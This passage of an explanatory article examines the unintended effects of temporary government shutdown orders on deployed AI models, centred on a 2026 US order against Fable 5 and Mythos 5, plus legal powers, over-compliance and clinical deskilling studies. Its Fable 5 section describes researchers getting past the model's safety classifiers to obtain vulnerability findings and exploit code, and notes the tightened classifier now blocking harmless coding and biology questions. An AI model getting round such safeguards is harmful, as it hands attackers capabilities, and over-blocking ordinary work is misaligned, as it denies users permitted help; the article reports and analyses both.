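# Unintended Consequences of Ordering a Temporary Shutdown of a Major AI Deployment

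## What a temporary shutdown order is

A temporary shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop running or using an AI system that is already in service and may be restarted later. Governments issue these orders, and so do managers of AI companies who halt their own products. In 2023, an order from Italy's data-protection authority took the chatbot ChatGPT offline in that country. A US order in June 2026 led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. A shutdown has effects well beyond its purpose, largely because other work already depends on the system when the order arrives.

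Suppose a hospital group's staff use an AI model every day to draft discharge letters. The hospital's software sends each patient's notes to the model, which runs on the computers of the company that sells it, and gets a draft back. At six on a Friday evening, a ministry notifies the company by letter that nobody may use the model after midnight until the company has repaired a fault in its safeguards. The night shift still has patients to send home. Staff will have to write the discharge letters by hand, find the old template program or open a different AI model in a browser, and the ministry's order doesn't address any of this.

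### The four elements

Four things define the order in this example: who gives it (the ministry), who must act on it (the company), what must stop (all use of one model) and what would end the stop (repaired safeguards). The provider is the company that makes the system available. The operator is the hospital group, which runs the system in its own work. (The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, uses "deployer" for this role and "operator" for everyone along the supply chain.) A site is any hospital where the system can be stopped separately. The fallback is whatever does the work during the stop, whether staff, an older program or another model.

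Problems can arise from any of the four. In the Fable 5 case, they arose from the third. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive barred foreign nationals and did not order a general public shutdown, but Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying. This is called over-compliance, which means stopping more than the order requires because a narrower stop is impossible or too risky for the party that must obey.

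Several other events look much like a temporary shutdown order to users. In an outage, nobody has forbidden the system to run, so it can return as soon as it is repaired. A permanent withdrawal has no condition for return, so operators can dismantle their connections to the system without wondering whether they will need them again. A rollback replaces the current version of a program with an earlier one, which leaves operators with something that works and that they have probably used before. A phase-out spreads the stop over weeks or months so that users can move to a fallback. A pause in training halts work on a future model while the models already on sale remain available.

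A ban that a government intends to be permanent can become temporary if a court suspends it, as happened with the US federal ban on Anthropic's Claude models of February 2026. Operators had to stop, or begin to, and could then start again. For studying consequences, it seems better to classify a ban by what operators experience than by what the government intended, because the disruption falls on operators either way. The fourth element, what would end the stop, can therefore depend on someone other than the body that gave the order. In the EU, for example, the Court of Justice can review every decision that the Commission takes under the AI Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A suspended ban is also likely to be harder to reverse than a stop announced as temporary, because operators who believed it was final will have cancelled contracts and deleted settings.

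South Korea's suspension of new downloads of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app in February 2025 is a different sort of hard case. Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had acknowledged neglecting some of the country's rules on personal data, and that the data-protection authority said the app's service would resume once it complied with the privacy law. The company agreed to the suspension, according to the authority's account in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025), and the app left the Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. People who already had the app could still use it, as DW's *DeepSeek* (2025) noted, and the website stayed up, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). The authority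 advised existing users not to enter personal information.

DeepSeek's agreement to the Korean measure matters little, because a company that accepts a proposal from a regulator examining it is hardly acting voluntarily. But the measure lacks the third element of a full shutdown order, since it stopped new users from getting the app and left the system running. Under the AI Act, "withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, while "recall" includes taking a system out of service or disabling it for people who already have it. The Korean measure was a withdrawal from the app stores, whereas a full shutdown order works like a recall.

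### Where the stop takes hold

An order has to take effect on some machine, and the choice of machine decides who loses the system.

A shutdown order is most powerful when it applies to the provider's own servers. Closed models run there and customers reach them over the internet, so the provider can cut off all users worldwide in an evening. The US directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. A provider can easily separate one model from another (Anthropic's other models stayed on) or one account from another, but it cannot separate users based on information it has never collected.

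Many customers get the same model from a cloud company that resells it on its own platform, under its own accounts. A shutdown at the reseller affects that company's customers but not the provider's direct customers. Whether an order that names only the provider also reaches the reseller's customers depends on who runs the servers and what the two companies have agreed.

A network block stops traffic between a network and the service. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek this way on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The block covers every computer on the network, but it doesn't affect a private phone using a mobile connection in the same office or a copy of the model already running inside the network.

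To stop that copy, somebody has to go to the operator's own machines. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose this route when it ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, including other vendors' tools built on DeepSeek's technology. Those tools are the hardest to remove because software with another company's name on it may fall within the order, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) explains, and an agency can only remove what it knows it has. DHS seems to have expected a delay, since it encouraged agencies to watch their network traffic between the date of the order and full removal, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. During such a delay, compliance is partial because some sites have stopped the system and others still run it.

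Shutdowns may increasingly have to be carried out on the operator's own machines. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026, instructs the national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their people depend on. If agencies meet that requirement by running models themselves, the provider will no longer be able to stop those models, and the agencies will have to carry out any later shutdown order site by site.

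A shutdown order is most limited when a model's weights can be downloaded. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the provider. Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish their weights. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado concludes that a switch-off power applies fully only to closed models on a vendor's servers, and that governments should evaluate open models before publication because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

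A government cannot recall model weights after their release, but an order can still have some effect. A government can press the publisher to take down the file, which slows new downloads. It can order companies in its territory to stop offering the model as a service. It can also forbid use by bodies it controls, as DHS did, without any help from the Chinese provider. None of these measures affects a copy on a private computer abroad. Nothing in the weights alerts their holders to an order either, so compliance depends entirely on those holders.

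Maldonado also concludes that if open or foreign models already have the capability that worries officials, stopping a closed model brings no security gain and sends users to models that no US authority can patch or switch off. Displacement is this movement of users, and the risks they create, to a substitute outside the order. Her argument depends on the substitute matching the stopped model on the dangerous task, which officials would have to test in each case.

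### The legal powers in force

To order shutdowns, governments have mostly used powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. Export controls are the least obvious of these, but they may apply even to a model that stays on an American server, because US rules treat giving certain technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh expected the June directive to rest partly on these rules, though he had not seen the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models. The deemed export rules are awkward to apply to an AI service because they depend on a person's nationality, while the provider identifies users by account.

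Data-protection authorities act against a system over its handling of personal data, as in Italy and South Korea, and their shutdown orders tend to state a remedy, which is to bring that handling into line with the law. Regulators that issue permits for driverless cars can take the cars off the road by suspending those permits.

Procurement bans cover only the government's own use. DHS issued its order against DeepSeek under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The order does not cover national security systems, and private businesses and individuals can still use the products. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the secretary signed the order on 24 July 2026 and must review it within a year and annually after that. The order is therefore open-ended rather than temporary. The restrictions took effect in late July,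 but DHS did not publish them until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies had 60 days from issuance to request an exception or more time, according to ExecutiveGov, so the deadline passed about four weeks before the order became public. An outside vendor with a DeepSeek-based tool in an agency may well have learned of the order too late to help the agency with its request.

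The EU is unusual in having written a power for AI models as such. (Officials in California proposed an emergency power in November 2026, but it needs approval from the legislature, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.) The EU power concerns general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms build into their own products. The European Commission has been able to enforce the obligations on providers of such models since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request providers to:

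- take appropriate measures to comply with their duties under Articles 53 and 54 of the Act;
- carry out mitigation measures, where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Although the measure is called a request, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the EU AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can choose to open a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in that dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed.

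*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes recall as the extreme end of a sequence that runs from requests for documents through evaluation of the model to corrective measures. The Commission will probably proceed this way, but the wording of Article 93 is looser. It requires a prior evaluation only for the second measure it lists. The third, which includes recall, need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Act also defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, and it is unclear how a provider would recall a model whose weights are public.

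A faster route opened on 10 August 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can now order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must find prima facie (on first examination) that the provider has broken the Act. The regulation gives providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that may lead to a fine, but it sets no minimum response time for interim measures and no limit on how long they can last. Of the four elements, then, EU law settles who orders and who must act, lists options for what must stop,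 and leaves what would end the stop largely to the individual decision.

### What "unintended" means

An effect of an order is unintended if the person who gave the order did not seek it, whether or not they could have foreseen it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote instead of "unanticipated" consequences, in a 1936 article that Econlib calls the first and most complete analysis of the idea. If a minister orders a shutdown knowing, with regret, that hospitals will lose their letter-drafting tool, that loss is anticipated but still unintended. Many effects of a shutdown order are of this kind. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat, whom Econlib also quotes, thought that a good economist must count both the visible effects and those that have to be foreseen.

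Officials' intentions can be hard to establish. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Without such details, the wording of the order is the best evidence of what officials intended. The directive named foreign nationals, so the loss of access for American customers counts as unintended unless evidence emerges that officials wanted it.

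The effect of an order is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a rival chatbot gains 10,000 users in the week after a shutdown. If it was already gaining 7,000 a week, the order accounts for about 3,000 of them. The same applies to harm, since the hospital in the example would have sent some discharge letters late that weekend anyway.

Under this definition, an unintended effect can be good or bad. Maldonado expects buyers to respond to the Fable 5 episode by splitting their work across several vendors, which she considers a tax on productivity. Doing so does cost money, but a hospital that keeps a second model ready in case of another order can also use it when its main supplier has an ordinary outage.

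## The 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and why it cut off everyone

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. The safety of the public launch therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

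The US government knew the launch was coming. Federal agencies had been experimenting with Mythos for several weeks and did not stop the launch, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary review of advanced models before release. That order expressly created no mandatory licensing regime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

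### From the Amazon report to the return of access

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials about the finding on Thursday 11 June, but accounts differ on how this came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he brought it up on a call already scheduled about something else. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios'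 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June and then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down. Amodei joined three calls with officials that day. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

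According to some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the letter. If the Anthropic source is right, the ninety minutes ended at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived. The sequence matters because officials asked for different things by phone and in writing. On the phone, they asked Anthropic to take both models down, and nobody seems to have cited a law that would have compelled this. The letter was legally binding but narrower.

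Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick gave no reason for it. He warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

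Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed off. It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies.

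On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The public had had access to it for about three days before the order, then lost access for nearly nineteen days.

### How a narrow order became a total one

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans using Fable 5 in the United States, but Anthropic did so anyway.

The order divided users by nationality as well as by location, and Anthropic says it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Many online services block users by country, using IP addresses to estimate where they are. That would have blocked most users abroad, but not a Canadian engineer in Ohio, who has an American IP address and was still covered by the order. A billing address doesn't reliably show nationality either.

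Business customers made this harder. Many of them use the model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, so a single account may carry requests from a whole company or its customers. Greenberg Traurig warned that an employer could breach the controls if its foreign staff used the model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated workflow. Checking the passport of whoever opened the account would not have prevented such a breach.

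Anthropic also had no time to build a system for collecting and checking proof of nationality from a large number of people, which would presumably have taken weeks. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence. As Lawfare explains, such a letter takes effect immediately and doesn't require the public consultation that a new rule would.

The remaining consideration was the penalty for getting it wrong. Suppose that a provider makes V dollars a day from permitted users and expects the order to last D days. Building a nationality check would cost K dollars. The check would miss n barred users, and the provider expects to pay f dollars for each, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Stopping everything is then cheaper whenever

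V × D < K + n × f.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 400,000 barred users and a check that catches 99% of them, so 4,000 get through. If each costs the provider an expected $10,000, its expected loss is $40 million. If permitted users bring in $2 million a day, the provider loses less by cutting off everyone whenever it expects the order to last less than 20 days, even if the check is free. The threat of prosecution adds to the incentive to cut off everyone, because managers can't really weigh a criminal charge against revenue.

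More generally, the recipient of a narrow order will cut off everyone if it cannot tell barred users from permitted ones by the time the order takes effect, or if its errors in doing so would cost it more than turning the permitted users away. Both conditions seem to have held for Anthropic on 12 June. Under the model, over-compliance should also fade if an order lasts, because the lost revenue grows every day while the check is mostly a one-off cost. Eighteen days may have been too short for this to happen.

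V should include the goodwill a provider loses by stopping without warning, but customers can blame the government instead, so the provider loses less by stopping everything than it might seem. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had been building Fable 5 into its products for law firms, sued the federal government on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company described Anthropic as having "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences".

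Licensing was not a practical solution, because approving each recipient suits a manufacturer shipping machines to known buyers much better than a service open to the public. Commerce could also impose the licence requirement more easily than it could grant relief from it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

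Anthropic had reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had long held that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that three advisory opinions to this effect were still on the bureau's website. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". But a company that disobeys an order while waiting for a court to rule risks penalties for each day of disobedience if the court upholds the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed its case.

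The letter of 26 June seems to me the best evidence for this explanation, because in it Commerce replaced nationality with a list of names.

A provider can quickly match named organisations to accounts. Because the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees, nobody had to check passports.

The same letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Until 30 June they still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the company was repairing. This may have slowed the repairs, though Anthropic hasn't said that it did.

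### Whether officials wanted a total stop

Over-compliance means doing more than the text of an order requires, but officials may want more than the text requires, and there is decent evidence that they did here. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the bypass or take the models off the market, and Politico reports that officials spent Friday urging the company to remove Fable 5 voluntarily. The executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to block a release. They could use export controls, but these apply only to foreign persons and transfers abroad.

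So at least some officials probably wanted Americans to lose Fable 5 until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, even though the letter didn't demand it. If so, over-compliance got the government a result it had no obvious power to order directly. Kessler's testimony is evidence against this, since he said the decision rested on the risks of the model's "dissemination", which fits the wording about foreign nationals.

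The loss of Mythos 5 is a better example of an unintended effect. Its users were vetted organisations looking for flaws in their own software, and Commerce restored access for the American ones first. But the Anthropic source says that the 1 p.m. demand covered both models, so it is uncertain whether even this loss was unintended.

### The dispute over the risk

Officials believed that the bypass gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities and that Anthropic was dismissing the problem. They consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt that they had "proof", a White House official told Politico. Another official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns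 about Chinese access*).

These complaints have a reasonable basis. Anthropic itself withheld the first Mythos model from the public in April because of the harm people could do with it. If only safeguards separate Fable 5 from a model of that kind, officials who hear of a workaround have grounds to ask for a pause while someone finds out how much the workaround lets users do.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave nobody a new ability. It reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

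The safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, and made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass can therefore get some of these probably harmless requests through without unblocking the dangerous ones, and Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this category. It contrasts this with a universal jailbreak, which would open up a range of harmful behaviour and which nobody had found for Fable 5 by 30 June.

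I think the crux is whether to judge a bypass by what it produced or by what it suggests about the safeguards.

 

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models nearly settles the matter if only the output counts. But the comparison is much less reassuring if officials feared that a variant of the technique would reach the abilities that set Mythos apart, because weaker models lack those abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed no Mythos-level capability, a claim based on its own testing.

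Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Her review was the closest thing to an outside check, although Anthropic gave her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to the government that weekend, according to the Miami Herald, but it is unclear how many of them had seen the report.

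The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a choice. A person close to the company told Politico that there was no begging, "just a declared 90 minute deadline" with no details of the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position was to do nothing, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Politico itself reported that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. Officials in a hurry could easily have taken this as a refusal, even if Anthropic meant it as an ordinary question. Almost everyone who described the calls did so anonymously.

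Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in the talks about the bypass and the controls. Lutnick's legal grounds fit this suspicion better than they fit a jailbreak, since one of them concerns the risk that technology will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Gizmodo, the letter did not mention cybersecurity.

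### What the government confirmed and what it never published

The government did not publish the June order, the reason for it or its legal basis when it acted, as Just Security noted at the time. The public learned the wording because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Kessler gave the fullest official account so far when he appeared before the House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review.

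When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models. The only account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't contradict the Amazon report, because a strong safeguard can still have a gap. But it is awkward for the government if its own testers thought well of the safeguards that prompted the order. Neither Commerce nor CAISI appears to have published an assessment that would clear this up.

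Later accounts haven't filled the gap. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis of the episode and the earlier federal ban on Claude, still says Commerce "reportedly" imposed the controls.

### What came back

The first letter stated no condition for ending the stop, so Anthropic had to negotiate one. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic eventually made a more modest fix, training a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how Fable 5 would do against a different technique.

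The repair made Fable 5 somewhat worse for ordinary programmers. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked questions about basic biology. The order did not cause all of these problems, since Fable 5 had restrictions on biology at launch and Anthropic said on 12 June that many users already found its safeguards too broad. Anthropic has not published how often the old and new classifiers block harmless requests, so the size of the change is unknown.

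When access returned, subscribers also faced a usage limit. Anthropic initially let them use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would need usage credits. It later extended paid subscribers' full access to 12 July. Anthropic did not connect the limit to the order, and a shortage of computing power would explain it equally well. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer for access than Anthropic's direct customers.

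Anthropic also made promises to the government. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity, with Mythos 5 limited to approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's own list is more detailed:

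- earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic says that the list combines existing work with new proposals, and it is hard to tell which items were conditions of the restart. The status of Mythos 5 is also unclear. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's written statement that "a license is no longer required" for either model. Yet Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which partners could have Mythos 5, apparently under a private understanding that had replaced the order.

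### Effects on customers

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of customers' losses from the stop. Legion alleges in a lawsuit that each day of the directive disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. Legion is an imperfect example of over-compliance, because its developers in Canada would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly as written. Only its American staff's loss of access went beyond what the order required.

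The only available figure is a forecast about Anthropic itself. During the stop, FutureSearch estimated that the chance of Anthropic pricing its share offering before 21 May 2027 had fallen from about 88% to about 78%. It attributed the drop more to what the company would have to disclose to investors than to lost demand.

The order probably disrupted most customers much less than a similar order against an established model would. Few organisations could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Mythos 5 was equally new, but its users had fewer alternatives because they had been given it to find flaws that other models missed.

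## What users lose and what they turn to

Most of Fable 5's customers could simply return to an older model, but an operator that has relied on a system for years can't go back so easily. Its loss in a halt is the difference between what the system would have done and what the fallback does, added up over the days the halt lasts. If the system produces work worth s a day, and the fallback produces work worth f(t) on day t, then for a halt of D days

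Loss = [s − f(1)] + [s − f(2)] + … + [s − f(D)].

The hospital group whose staff use an AI model for discharge letters might finish 500 letters a day with its help. Without it, they might manage 350 on the first day and 25 more each day after that, until they level off at 450. Over a ten-day halt, the group would fall 750 letters short. If the staff had stayed in practice and managed 450 from the start, the shortfall would have been 500. Lack of practice therefore accounts for 250 letters, a third of the shortfall, all in the first four days.

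Some of the lost work may only be delayed, since staff can clear a backlog once the model returns. Users can also be better off during a shutdown if fixing the system's mistakes takes more time than the system saves, which may have been true for some Italian programmers in 2023.

### Why the fallback decays

The better a system works, the less often staff use the fallback. They lose practice at the old way of working, and new recruits never learn it. The hospital's old template program may still run, but nobody updates it when the format of the letters changes, and sooner or later someone cancels the licence to save money. A second AI model is a more reliable fallback because its provider maintains it for other customers, although the hospital may never have tested its connection to that model.

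People get worse at working alone through habit as well as lack of practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, lists automation bias (trusting the software's output without checking it properly) and cognitive offloading (leaving the thinking to the software) among the mechanisms of deskilling. People can pick up both habits within weeks, long before they forget how to do the job.

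Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct measurements of this. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded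 the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

Before they had the software, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

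The detection rate was 25.3% on days when the software was on, about 3 points higher than on days without it but about 3 points lower than before anyone had it. Taken at face value, these figures mean the doctors gained nothing from the software but would still lose something if a regulator stopped it, because their unassisted performance had dropped in the meantime. Neither of these 3-point gaps is statistically secure, so this is more of an illustration than a finding. But it shows why an operator should estimate its loss from how well its staff work without the system today, not how well they worked before they had it.

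The main weakness of the Polish study is that other things changed between the two periods it compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have looked less carefully. The study had no data on how long they spent looking, which would have helped to test this. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also showed the largest falls, and a centre that has had an unusually good quarter tends to drop back. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors were probably missing mostly the less dangerous growths.

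*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such skill loss only in this study. But many clinicians are concerned about it. In a survey of US health-care workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too heavily on AI.

In the Polish centres the software was off one day and back on another, whereas a shutdown order keeps it off. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines a closer case. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

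| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and they lost that help when it was removed. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the results after removal were almost exactly the same as before the software was introduced. Part of the gain remained in the unadjusted results, mostly because three of the less experienced doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did very few examinations in the last phase.

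Pedersen and colleagues found no significant fall among the experienced doctors either, but their estimate is imprecise. The lower end of the confidence interval is a fall of roughly 5 points, a little smaller than the Polish result, so the study is better evidence against a large lasting loss than against any loss at all.

The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' skills decline while they use the software and recover after it is removed. The experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase took place on average about four months after those in the phase with the software, so a dip in the first week or two without it would barely show up in the data. If this explanation is correct, staff perform worst just after an order takes effect, as in the hospital example, and a long halt does less harm per day than a short one.

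Only people who once had a skill can recover it in this way. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Neither study covers doctors who trained with the software from the start, and in many trades people trained this way will make up a growing share of the staff.

Some evidence also suggests that skills needn't decline at all. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, followed doctors for three years after detection software was introduced and found that their unassisted detection rates did not fall. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". However, the doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

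### Italy's ChatGPT order of 2023

The best evidence on what users lose in an actual shutdown comes from Italy. On 30 March 2023 the country's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, according to ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts*, and it objected that ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains that OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

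The order concerned data, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian IP addresses on 31 March. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check to keep out children under 13 and giving users a way to object to the use of their data in training. Blocking by location matched the Garante's order fairly well because that order applied by territory. This was not possible with the Fable 5 order, which applied by nationality.

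Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, criticized the order, complaining that many companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* argues that the Garante misunderstood what is distinctive about the technology. The order was useful to economists because it came without warning and affected only one country, so they could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had access to ChatGPT.

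#### Programmers

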